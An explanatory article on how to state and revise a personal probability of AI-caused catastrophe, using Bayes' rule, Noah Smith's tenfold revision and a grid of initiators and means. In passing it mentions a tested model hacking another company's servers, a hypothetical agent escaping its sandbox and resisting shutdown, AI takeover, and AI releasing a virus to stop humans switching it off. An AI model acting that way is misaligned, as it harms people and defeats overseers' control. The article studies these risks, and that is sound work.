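# Updating a personal probability of AI-caused doom across several scenarios

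## What a P(doom) figure states and how a probability is revised

P(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential or civilisation-scale catastrophe. Some people use "doom" to mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, as Scribner explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Published figures range from below 0.01%, given by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.99%, given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

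Many people who give a P(doom) figure base it on one scenario, most often one in which a superintelligence (an AI system smarter than the smartest humans) pursues its own goals. If such a person comes to think that AI could also cause a catastrophe in another way, such as by helping someone engineer a pandemic, their figure should change. The size of the change depends partly on judgement and partly on arithmetic.

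### From a forum comment to the general press

The programmer Tim Tyler made the earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. Tyler, a sceptic, wanted to know why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. The term remained shorthand on forums and in laboratories until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI.

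P(doom) reached a much wider audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), then wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes the post in full. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that the figure was Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's. Hubinger later said that the risk from today's models remains low. Insiders had said similar things for years, and the economist Tim Harford, in the *Financial Times* of 23 September 2026, could only guess why this post provoked such a strong reaction. He suggested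 it was the timing, because a model being tested at OpenAI had recently hacked the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face.

Hubinger named an outcome (all humans dead) and a deadline (ten years, so September 2036). Two articles about the claim changed the deadline. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) uses "within the next decade" in the body but "this decade" in the summary at the top. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quotes the post correctly but a few lines later gives the claim as extinction "by 2030".

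The slip is large. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years implies only about 4.4% by the end of 2030. Someone who believed 10% by the end of 2030, and expected the same yearly risk afterwards, would have to put the ten-year figure at about 22%. Hubinger's worry also concerns systems nobody has built yet, so the early years probably carry less than an even share of the risk.

### What a personal probability is

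An insurer's probability of a car accident comes from counting past accidents. Nobody can count past extinctions by AI, so a P(doom) figure has to be a probability of another kind: a measure, from 0 to 1, of how confident one person is, given what that person knows. One way to pin it down is by comparison with a chance device. A person whose probability for an event is 10% should not care whether a prize depends on that event or on a ten-sided die landing on 1. (For extinction the comparison has to stay imaginary, since nobody could collect.)

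Two people can hold different probabilities for the same event without either making a logical error, but each person's own figures must be consistent. The probabilities that something happens and that it does not must add up to 100%, and no outcome can be more probable than a broader outcome that includes it. These constraints largely determine how somebody revises a total.

### Endpoint, horizon and condition

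A P(doom) figure has a definite meaning only when its owner names an endpoint (the outcome being forecast) and a horizon (the date by which it must happen). Many figures also depend on a condition, such as "if highly capable AI is built".

The outcomes people count as doom differ a great deal. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Their existential category includes extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that can't be removed. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a narrower definition in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, where he speaks of "literally everyone on the planet dying". Because extinction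 is one kind of existential catastrophe, a person's probability for extinction can't exceed their probability for existential catastrophe. No such rule links disempowerment with mass death, because AI systems could take all the important decisions away from people without causing mass death.

People who skip this step can disagree without knowing what they disagree about. A reader of King (2024), *Stop talking about p(doom)*, illustrated the problem with a dialogue between Alice and Bob, who both think that humanity will very probably lose control to AI and that AI will probably not kill everyone. Alice says 90% because she counts loss of control as doom, while Bob says 5% because he counts only extinction. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge. King lists other meanings people give the term, including death within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly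 after superintelligence arrives, if it arrives. King advises people to describe the event they have in mind instead of using the term.

In April 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave separate probabilities for separate events. The forum post *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces them. In his estimates, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most humans" means more than half.

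| Event | Probability | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% everything else |

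Christiano's P(doom) could accurately be reported as 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what counts as doom. The rows should not be added together because they overlap, with the 11% included in both the first and the second. The horizon starts when powerful AI arrives, so the figures cannot be compared with a forecast for 2050 without a probability for the arrival date.

In the second row, 9 of the 20 percentage points that Christiano gave to mass death involve no takeover. Someone who considered only a rebellious superintelligence, and so adopted the 11% figure, would leave out nearly half of Christiano's probability of mass death.

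The actions a P(doom) figure assumes people will take can matter as much as the outcomes it counts as doom. Christiano said his published figures account for the efforts people will make to prevent disaster. If people made no effort to avoid a takeover, his 15% for systems built by humans would rise to something like 50%, though he doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent possibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to a figure given without conditions for a related reason. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he asks for the probability of doom given a course of action, and says he would rather hear the minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction.

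### Conditional probability, odds and Bayes' rule

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of A in those cases where B holds:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Christiano's table supplies an example. He gave 22% to a takeover and 11% to a takeover that kills most humans, so his probability of mass death given a takeover was 11/22, or one half. (The 11% counts only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, but he put nearly all of the takeover risk in those years as well.)

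The same formula, rearranged, gives the probability of a chain of events: P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B). Suppose one person says 20%, meaning "if highly capable AI is built by 2050", and another says 10% with no condition. If both think there is an even chance of building such AI by then, and neither sees much danger from weaker systems, their estimates agree, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Bengio's 2023 figure of about 20% drew on such a chain. Its inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two multiply to a little over 25%, so other considerations presumably lowered the result.

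Converting a probability into odds makes it easier to revise. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 50% is odds of 1:1, 10% is 1:9, and 1% is 1:99. Dividing the first number in the odds by the sum of the two gives the probability again.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, is then a single multiplication:

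new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In an invented example, someone gives a 2% probability, or odds of 1:49, to the hypothesis that AI causes the death of more than 10% of people by 2050. A government laboratory then reports that an AI agent escaped its test environment and resisted shutdown for a week. The person judges that such a report had a 60% chance of appearing by now if the world is on course for the catastrophe, and a 20% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3. Multiplying the original odds by 3 gives new odds of 3:49, which is a probability of 3/52, or about 5.8%.

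Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 worlds like this one, 20 are heading for the catastrophe, and the report appears in 12 of them. It also appears in 196 of the other 980. That makes 208 worlds with the report, 12 of which end in the catastrophe.

The size of the revision depends on the ratio, and even an alarming report can have a ratio close to 1. If this one had been 60% likely either way, the probability should have stayed at 2%. If no report appears, the ratio is 40% to 80%, or one half, and the probability should fall from 2% to about 1%. A person who would raise the figure on hearing such news therefore has to lower it gradually as time passes without any. Ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent, so ten articles about Hubinger's post count as one piece of evidence.

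The next table shows what one strength of evidence, a likelihood ratio of 10, does from different starting points.

| Starting probability | Starting odds | Probability after a likelihood ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1:999 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1:99 | 9.2% |
| 10% | 1:9 | 53% |
| 50% | 1:1 | 91% |
| 60% | 3:2 | 94% |

Raising a probability from 0.1% to 1% takes far stronger grounds than raising it from 50% to 60%, even though the first change is only 0.9 percentage points and the second is ten. The first multiplies the odds by about 10, from 1:999 to 1:99, while the second multiplies them by only 1.5, from 1:1 to 3:2. The grounds needed for the first change would have moved someone at 50% to 91%. The economics writer Noah Smith made a change of the first kind in 2026, when he publicly raised his probability about tenfold.

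Odds measure how much a person has learned, or should have learned, but they are the wrong scale for deciding what to do. If a catastrophe would kill a given number of people, the expected loss rises in proportion to its probability, so an increase of 10 percentage points adds about eleven times as much expected loss as an increase of 0.9 points.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

Many critics think P(doom) figures are meaningless. Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" because nobody has measured anything and the speaker's reputation stands in for data. She adds that averaging many such hunches only produces another baseless number. Harford discusses Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made forecasters accountable by having them define an event, set a deadline and wait to see whether it happened. This test works poorly for human extinction because nobody would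 be left to check the forecast. Scribner reports that Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

The most careful version comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is induction from a reference class, a set of similar past events, such as the past accidents insurers use. Extinction by AI has no such class, and they do not think animal extinctions or the industrial revolution provide any evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, makes a similar point about deaths that AI has already caused. Extrapolating from those deaths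 would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but the estimate would reflect present technology, not the future systems people fear.

The second way is to deduce the probability from a trusted theory. This works tolerably for asteroids, because physics links the size of an impact to its frequency and effects, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no similar theory for technological progress and governance. That leaves the forecaster's judgement, backed by a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. That forecaster overstates every smaller risk, sometimes enormously. But only about one event in a hundred falls in the range where the two differ, and their scores on those events differ very little. An observer would need something like a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule,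 and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster score higher. A good record on elections and wars therefore cannot show whether a forecaster's 1% for extinction should have been one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is narrower than Shendruk's. They accept that one can in principle give a probability for a unique event, and they don't object to forecasts that inform private decisions. They reject costly public policy that rests on the numbers. A reader replied under the essay that the uncertainty makes low figures as untrustworthy as high ones, and that policies should hold up whether the risk turns out to be large or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a note that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That principle applies to government, and it gives an individual trying to form an honest opinion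 no reason to lean towards low numbers.

The usual defence of explicit figures is that vague words are worse. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman (2024) argues that numbers make people accountable and can work alongside scenario planning. Hickman is a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus. The forum post *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that giving a number is useful because it leads people to ask for the reasons behind it.

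Putting numbers on beliefs can also reveal commitments that people may not have noticed they held. In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put P(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at no less than 9%. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that, if AI does bring doom, Buterin thinks there is at least a 75% chance that it will be extinction by 2050. Christiano's table implies at most 20/46, or 43%, for a comparable outcome. Nobody could have detected that disagreement if both had said only that they were "quite worried". Numbers can also reveal contradictions, as when someone gives 1% to an AI-assisted pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity but 0.5% to AI killing a tenth of humanity by any means.

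This defence is weaker than its supporters sometimes suppose, because figures can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. A person at 0.01% and a person at 40% can both pass every test of consistency. The defence also doesn't justify the precision of the figures. A factor of ten in odds either side of 10% runs from about 1% to 53%. That is a very wide band, but it excludes both LeCun's and Yampolskiy's figures, so one of King's readers was too harsh in complaining that a guess good only to within a factor of ten covers everything from 0% to 100%. Christiano claimed no more than half a significant figure for his numbers, and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% on another, usually with no new evidence in between. Moving from 33% to 66% is a fourfold change in odds, and when a person's answers vary that much, a single revision smaller than about fourfold is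 hard to tell from noise.

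## A worked case: how Noah Smith's estimate rose about tenfold

Noah Smith is an economist whose newsletter, Noahpinion, has about 441,000 subscribers. In 2023 he wrote that chatbots were not going to destroy the human race. By March 2026 he put the probability of AI causing human extinction or the collapse of civilisation at roughly 10%. He published his reasoning along the way, so readers can try to work out how much of the change came from new facts, from a scenario he had neglected, and from a change in which outcomes he counted.

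### From chatbots to agents

Smith (2023), in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, began by listing ways humanity could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons, an asteroid strike, mass suicide, extermination by robots and environmental catastrophe. He then looked for a way that a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could cause any of these, and found none he thought plausible. LLMs only produced text, and only when asked. Robots don't take orders by reading text, so he saw no way for an LLM to command an army of them. An LLM might explain to a terrorist how to make a bioweapon, but only by repeating information from books and websites that a determined terrorist could already find with a search engine.

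Viruses and killer robots, the two routes Smith took most seriously in 2026, were on his list three years earlier. He had dismissed them because he thought AI at the time could do very little to bring either about.

Smith later put the chance of total extinction at 0.1%, in an episode of Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates* released on 5 January 2026. He was thinking of a superintelligence with alien aims, which he calls a "computer god", and he couldn't see why it would bother to kill anyone. Shapira read the figure back to him in March, and he confirmed it.

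In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (February 2026), Smith answered readers who had asked why he had started to sound so gloomy. He said this was partly because his rabbit had been ill and he was in a bad mood, and partly because of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In 2023 he had overlooked that computer code is also a language, and one that an LLM can learn unusually well because it is easy to check whether a program works. By 2026 people were "vibe coding", or describing the software they wanted and letting AI write it, and an AI that can write and run software can do much more than talk.

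He went through three ways this could end badly:

- **Robots.** An AI that wanted to replace humanity would first need to control mining, chipmaking and the manufacture of robots. Smith thought that was years away. He also argued that an AI able to do all this would see peaceful coexistence as a better bet than genocide, since smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful.
- **Starvation.** AI will soon write the software that runs tractors and food processing. If that software stopped working, there might be too few human programmers left to fix it. Smith ranked this fairly low because many companies make AI, and people could probably call in a different one for the repair.
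- **Bioterrorism.** A terrorist could strip the safeguards from a near-cutting-edge AI, have it design a hundred deadly viruses, and then have it hack automated laboratories to make and release them. This was at the top of his list.

Smith attached no probability of his own to any of the three. He had a ranking before he had a number.

### The genie and the god

Smith returned to *Doom Debates* on 17 March 2026, for an episode that Shapira titled *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* He described three stages of AI: chatbot, genie and god. A chatbot talks, while a genie is extremely capable and can work alone for a long time, but has no settled aims of its own and carries out the wishes of whoever controls it. A god has a will and stable goals. Smith now expects AI to become very powerful and autonomous well before it has stable goals, so people will have to live with genies before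 gods. The economist Chad Jones had told him something similar, that the worst possibilities now look likely to come before the best ones.

Smith thinks a genie is more dangerous than a god. He doubts that a god would have a reason to kill everyone, but a genie could do it on the orders of someone who wants everyone dead, and a few people do. In the scenario he considers most likely, an angry teenager tells AI agents to set up a shell company, design deadlier versions of the COVID virus and order samples from a laboratory. The teenager then spreads them in public places.

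Researchers call this misuse, meaning harm in which a person directs an AI system that does as it is told. In Smith's second-ranked scenario, an agent misunderstands a harmless instruction and makes the virus by mistake. That counts as misalignment, even though the system has no will of its own, because it pursues an aim its user did not intend. Smith's 10% for "the genie route" includes both scenarios, so it is slightly too high as an estimate for misuse alone.

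Smith considered a virus the most likely way for AI to kill people, with a killer robot army "a distant second" and everything else very unlikely. He doubted that even launching every nuclear weapon would bring down civilisation, partly because he dismissed the danger of nuclear winter, a disputed position.

By his own account, Smith changed his mind most about obedience. He told Shapira that he had always expected agents to become capable, but not to stick to a human's objective for so long while working unsupervised. He had assumed that more powerful agents would start to refuse orders, or would misbehave early enough to alarm people and slow the technology down. If they stay obedient instead, nothing would stop a murderous person from using a very powerful tool. (For the same reason, he says that reports of agents going rogue lower his P(doom).) He also doesn't think the agents have to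 be very reliable. He thinks driving a car down a street takes more reliability than killing the world. In a version of the teenager story that he published in August, the five viruses that work, out of a hundred, are enough.

Shapira found it odd that Smith accepted that godlike AI was possible yet worried mainly about a virus. Smith replied that new technologies tend to do their worst damage early, before societies adapt. Industrial warfare killed more than 60 million people in the early 1940s. Governments then built about 70,000 strategic nuclear weapons, by his count, before cutting their stockpiles to roughly a twelfth. Shapira doubted that superintelligence would follow this pattern, and Smith conceded that nobody is an expert in things that have never happened. His examples all involve tools that people controlled. That makes them reasonable evidence about the genie scenario, but they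 give little support to his low figure for the god scenario, which he left almost unchanged.

### Why a new route adds probability

Smith told Shapira that learning of a way for AI to kill people that he hadn't thought of would raise his figure, because it would add another possibility of doom. This reasoning holds if the old figure made no allowance for unidentified routes. Smith's seems to have made none, since he says he was thinking only about the god.

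Smith should therefore add the new route to his old figure rather than replace it. If he gives 10% to a collapse caused by genies and, if civilisation survives them, 1% to a collapse caused by a god, the total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 10.9%, which is close to 10%. But someone who started at 30% for the god and then accepted Smith's argument about genies should move to 37%. Updating to 10% because Smith did would be a serious mistake.

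### What the figures cover

Smith has given several numbers, and they refer to different outcomes. *Here's how we're all going to die* added two more in August 2026.

| When Smith gave it | Probability | Outcome | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 episode | 0.1% | Human extinction | Superintelligence |
| March 2026, looking back | About 1% | Collapse of civilisation | Superintelligence |
| March 2026 | About 10% | Extinction or collapse | Genie-like AI, chiefly through a virus |
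| August 2026 | About 10% | Collapse of civilisation | AI-enabled bioterrorism alone |
| August 2026 | About 30% | "Truly world-changing" destruction | AI-enabled bioterrorism alone |

In the March interview, Shapira recalled Smith's earlier 0.1% and asked for his current figure, which Smith put at 10%. The comparable earlier figure is his 1% for collapse, which gives the tenfold rise in the episode's title. The 0.1% was for a different outcome, so a listener who compared it with the 10% could easily conclude, wrongly, that Smith's estimate had risen a hundredfold.

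The mistake is about as large in odds, which rise 11-fold when the probability goes from 1% to 10% but 111-fold when it goes from 0.1% to 10%. Someone who compared the wrong pair would think Smith had found reasons about ten times as strong as his update required.

Smith's current view on extinction is unclear. He told Shapira that he would expect some people to survive, and that he didn't know whether they could rebuild. When Shapira suggested 5% for a collapse with no recovery, Smith said he didn't understand the question well enough to give a useful number. His old figures imply that about one collapse in ten would kill everyone. If that share still held, his probability of extinction would now be about 1%, also a tenfold rise. But the share is probably smaller for a virus, which leaves resistant and isolated people alive, than for a hostile superintelligence, which could hunt them down.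 His probability of extinction has therefore probably risen by less than his probability of collapse. In the August scenario, about a tenth of humanity survives.

The starting estimate is also uncertain. Smith gave the 1% figure in March, while explaining how far he had moved, and hedged it with "maybe" and "or something". His odds rose only 5-fold if the true figure was 2%, but 22-fold if it was 0.5%. The 10% isn't much more certain, since he reached it partly by pressing AI models that had started at 1.5%.

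The August figures are also hard to reconcile with the March one. If viruses, robots and misunderstood instructions added up to 10% in March, and bioterrorism alone is 10% in August, then either the total has risen or the other routes are negligible. Smith gave the August numbers off the top of his head, adding that he is fairly calm about most AI risks, and he probably hadn't checked them against the March figure.

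The table omits human disempowerment. Shortly before the February post, Smith had written that AI will inevitably disempower humanity. He doesn't treat this as doom, because he pictures machines that look after people kindly. Grey and Segerie, however, count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. Under their definition, Smith's P(doom) would have been close to 100% all along instead of rising about tenfold.

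### "Probably about ten percent" a year earlier

Partway through the March interview, Shapira asked how Smith would have answered the same question a year earlier. "Well, probably about ten percent, I think," Smith replied. Shapira said he had thought they were going to announce a big update.

Taken literally, the reply means that Smith had believed 10% all along. That would contradict the 1% he had given for collapse a few minutes earlier, and he immediately said that his probability had changed. He then explained that he meant he would have reached his current conclusion back then if someone had travelled back in time and told him what AI agents would be like. This is a claim about how he reasons, and it's compatible with almost any figure for what he believed at the time.

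Shapira then asked what estimate the earlier Smith would have given if he had learned nothing about the progress of agents but had spent many hours thinking through every possible route to disaster. Smith didn't give a number. He did agree with Shapira's summary that his estimate had changed because he had earlier fixed on superintelligence and never given the other routes proper attention. He then amended that summary, saying he had imagined AI agents before, but with objectives that depended less on what people told them to do.

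If a few hours of thought would have taken Smith to 10%, his 1% was a poor estimate even when he held it. His revision would then be a case of awareness growth, which means starting to consider a possibility one had previously missed. But if he needed to see how AI agents behave, the 1% may have been reasonable at the time, and the 10% is a response to evidence.

His own writing suggests that both played a part. He had listed bioweapons in 2023, and he told Shapira that he already knew the previous year that a virus was one of the few things that could kill off humanity. He did not yet believe that an AI could do most of the work for a terrorist, and coding agents gave him evidence about that. But coding agents had been in wide use for months when he gave the 0.1% estimate, so their arrival can't fully explain why it rose between January and March. Much of the rise probably came from turning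 his attention to them.

### Gary Marcus's revision of July 2025

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, also raised his figure in public after appearing on *Doom Debates*. In May 2025 he told Shapira that extinction was very unlikely because people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he put the chance at "maybe 3%".

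His reason was Elon Musk, whose company xAI had unveiled Grok 4 on 9 July. The chatbot produced antisemitic and violent text, which the company seemed unable to stop. Musk said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. Marcus noted that Musk also hoped to build tens of billions of robots and had enormous political influence. Marcus began to worry that a reckless and very powerful person could release an AI that nobody controlled, though he thought the chance of Musk releasing a billion robots within the decade was close to zero.

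Marcus meant literal extinction both times, so he avoided the confusion in Smith's case. But he described his starting estimate only as "vanishingly unlikely", which is too vague to show how much he revised it. His odds tripled if he meant 1%, but rose about 31-fold if he meant 0.1%.

The two men also draw opposite lessons from AI that misbehaves. Grok's failures raised Marcus's figure because his scenario depends on an AI that its owner can't control, whereas Smith's main scenario depends on one that does exactly what its user asks. Marcus had also considered home-made bioweapons, but expected people to stop them before they came close to wiping out humanity. He and Smith may not disagree on this, since Smith gives most of his 10% to a collapse with survivors.

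### Questions for anyone making a similar revision

Smith and Shapira spent several minutes trying to reconstruct what Smith had believed a few months earlier, and never quite managed it. A person who writes down the endpoint and the routes behind an old figure before changing it won't have to reconstruct them later.

Smith gave no deadline for his 10%. He talked about what AI will be like over the next twenty years or so, and he set the August scenario in 2029. The choice of deadline matters here, as it did for Hubinger's claim. If the yearly risk is constant, 10% over twenty years implies only about 2.5% by the end of 2030.

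A higher estimate can come from a new route to doom or from an old route that now looks more likely. If the route is old, some step in it that used to look impossible should now look possible. For Smith, that step was an AI carrying out the work of making a virus. He had earlier imagined it only describing the method. The size of the revision should depend on how much that step had lowered the earlier estimate.

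Belshaw (2026) reports in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* that Smith says he is no expert in biology, and that Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses computationally, thinks biology makes the virus Smith describes very unlikely. In *AI biosecurity*, Smith and Naam (2026) acknowledge that a number of biologists object, but reply that experts in other fields have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would catch up with them.

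In March, Smith named two things that would bring his estimate back down: good evidence that a supervirus will always be extremely hard to engineer, and good evidence that an agent's safeguards are extremely hard to remove. Both are specific enough for him to recognize if they appear.

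## Listing the pathways without fixing on one of them

Noah Smith listed bioweapons and killer robots in 2023 but left both out of the estimate he gave in January 2026. People can evidently fail to count a danger they have already thought of. A written list helps if the person looks at it while choosing the numbers. But psychologists have found that the way people divide up a set of causes can raise or lower the total without any new information.

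### A grid of initiators and means

A superintelligence is an initiator, something that starts a catastrophe, while an engineered pandemic is a means, something that does the harm. Informal lists of AI dangers often present the two as alternatives, but a superintelligence could kill people with an engineered virus, and then both entries would describe the same event.

Adding up the probabilities in such a list counts some catastrophes twice. Suppose someone gives 4% to a catastrophe that a superintelligence starts and 6% to an AI-assisted pandemic. If 2.5 percentage points of the 4% are for a superintelligence using a virus, the 6% also includes them, and the total is 7.5% instead of 10%. The list also leaves out some catastrophes, such as a dictator turning obedient robot soldiers on the population.

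A grid with initiators down the side and means along the top avoids both mistakes. The entries below are examples.

| Initiator | Pathogen | Robot forces | Infrastructure failure | Other means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human misuse | A terrorist has AI agents design a virus and order samples | A coup leader turns armed robots on the population | Extortionists use AI to shut down power grids that nobody can restart | A ruling group uses AI surveillance to make its power permanent |
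| Misaligned AI | An AI system releases a virus to remove the people who could switch it off | An AI system takes command of an army's robots | AI systems that run farms and power stations stop serving people | AI systems gradually take every important decision away from people |
| Conflict between states | A government at war releases a virus that spreads beyond its target | Autonomous armies escalate a border war before leaders can stop it | Two countries wreck each other's food and power supplies with AI-run cyberattacks | An AI warning system's false alarm during a crisis starts a nuclear war |
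| Accident | A vaccine laboratory leaks a virus that AI helped to design | A software fault makes armed robots fire on civilians in many cities | A faulty update stops the software behind tractors and food processing | An AI-designed chemical does lasting damage before anyone notices |

The rows need firm boundaries. Misuse covers deliberate harm by anyone using obedient AI, except governments fighting each other. Those wars get their own row because the chance of war depends on different things from the chance of terrorism. An accident is a catastrophe that nobody intended and in which the AI pursued no unintended aim. Smith's agent that makes a virus by mistake therefore belongs in the misaligned row, while his scenario of mass starvation after farm software fails is an accident.

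Many catastrophes would have several causes, so the person also needs a rule for classifying them. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 essay for a competition run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, considers a power-seeking AI that corrupts public debate until a nuclear war breaks out. It classifies this as loss of control over AI, not as war. Classifying catastrophes by whatever started the sequence is sensible, mainly because it puts each one in only one category.

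People often neglect the accident row because they are used to stories with villains. Yudkowsky (2008) argued that if Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake, since even reckless and greedy people need a world to enjoy their gains in. Smith's worry about misuse partly answers this, since one person who wants everyone dead would be enough. Yudkowsky's "mistake" is also much broader than the accident row, because it includes people who unintentionally build a misaligned AI, so his argument is a poor reason to give that row most of the probability.

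Someone revising an old figure can use the grid as follows:

1. Write the endpoint and horizon above it, and cross out any cell that could not plausibly reach that endpoint. A failure of farm software might kill a tenth of humanity, but it would hardly kill everyone.
2. In each remaining cell, write a sentence saying who does what and how the harm grows large enough to count. If no sentence comes to mind, leave the cell blank for now, which is different from giving it zero.
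3. Mark the cells that the old figure covered.
4. Merge cells whose probabilities depend on the same evidence.
5. Add a line for the residual, the probability set aside for pathways not on the list.
6. Only then start putting in numbers.

Marking the old cells prevents a common mistake. Someone who has always imagined a superintelligence using a virus has filled only one cell in the pandemic column, though they may feel that they have "already counted pandemics". The cell for a pandemic started by a terrorist is still empty, and filling it should raise their total.

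### What happens to causes that are not on the list

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when a list of causes is incomplete. They showed students fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the ways something can go wrong into branches. The problem was a car that fails to start. Students imagined 100 trips delayed by starting trouble and divided them among the branches. One group saw six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel, other engine problems and mischief) plus a seventh for all other problems. Two more groups saw only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems".

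Students with the full tree put 7.8% of the failures under "all other problems". One of the shortened trees left out the starting system, ignition and mischief, so that branch should have risen to 46.8% to cover them. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), a later account by the same three psychologists, reports that it only doubled. The students had assigned the missing share, roughly 30 percentage points, to the causes still listed. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

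A second experiment replicated this result and added another that bears more directly on P(doom). Students who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start at all. So omitting a cause misdirects people about which cause to worry about and can also lower their estimate of the total probability.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as against an alternative A, is then

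P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s stands for support. Unpacking, which means replacing a broad category with its named parts, usually increases support, either because it reminds people of something they had forgotten or because it makes a familiar possibility more prominent. In one well-known experiment, people put the share of American deaths due to natural causes at 58%. Others, who judged heart attacks, cancer and other natural causes separately, gave figures that added up to 73%.

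An invented example shows how this could change a P(doom) figure. If "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "it does not" has a support of 19, the person says 5%. Now somebody splits the catastrophe into misuse, with a support of 0.9, and everything else, with 0.8. The total support for catastrophe rises to 1.7 and the probability to 1.7/20.7, or 8.2%, although the person has learned nothing about AI. If the person also thinks through the ways a catastrophe might be averted, such as better vaccines or attackers who make mistakes, and the support for "it does not" rises to 30, the probability falls to 5.4%. Anyone who lists pathways to catastrophe should therefore spend comparable effort listing the ways it might be averted.

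Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same effect among doctors. They described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford and asked for the probabilities of different diagnoses, which all the doctors knew had to add up to 100%. Half were given gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above" as options, and they put 50% on "none of the above". The other half were also given appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. They put 69% on those three and "none of the above" together, and their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

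For many people who give a P(doom), superintelligence is in the same position as gastroenteritis, which was one of two named explanations and lost half its probability when three more were added. The comparison isn't exact, because the patient definitely had something, so a new diagnosis could gain probability only if the others lost it. Doom isn't certain, so a P(doom) figure can rise when a new pathway is added.

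The omissions can affect decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a patient with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did, although all of those conditions were possible under both descriptions.

A longer list can also be less accurate, as another of their experiments suggests. They gave 52 doctors in Tel Aviv a case of a man admitted after a heart attack, and asked each for the probability of just one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for death in hospital, 26% for death within a year of leaving, 55% for survival of one to ten years, and 69% for survival beyond ten. Exactly one of these must happen, so the averages should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. On average, the doctors overestimated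 whichever outcome they were asked about, compared with the frequencies in the medical literature.

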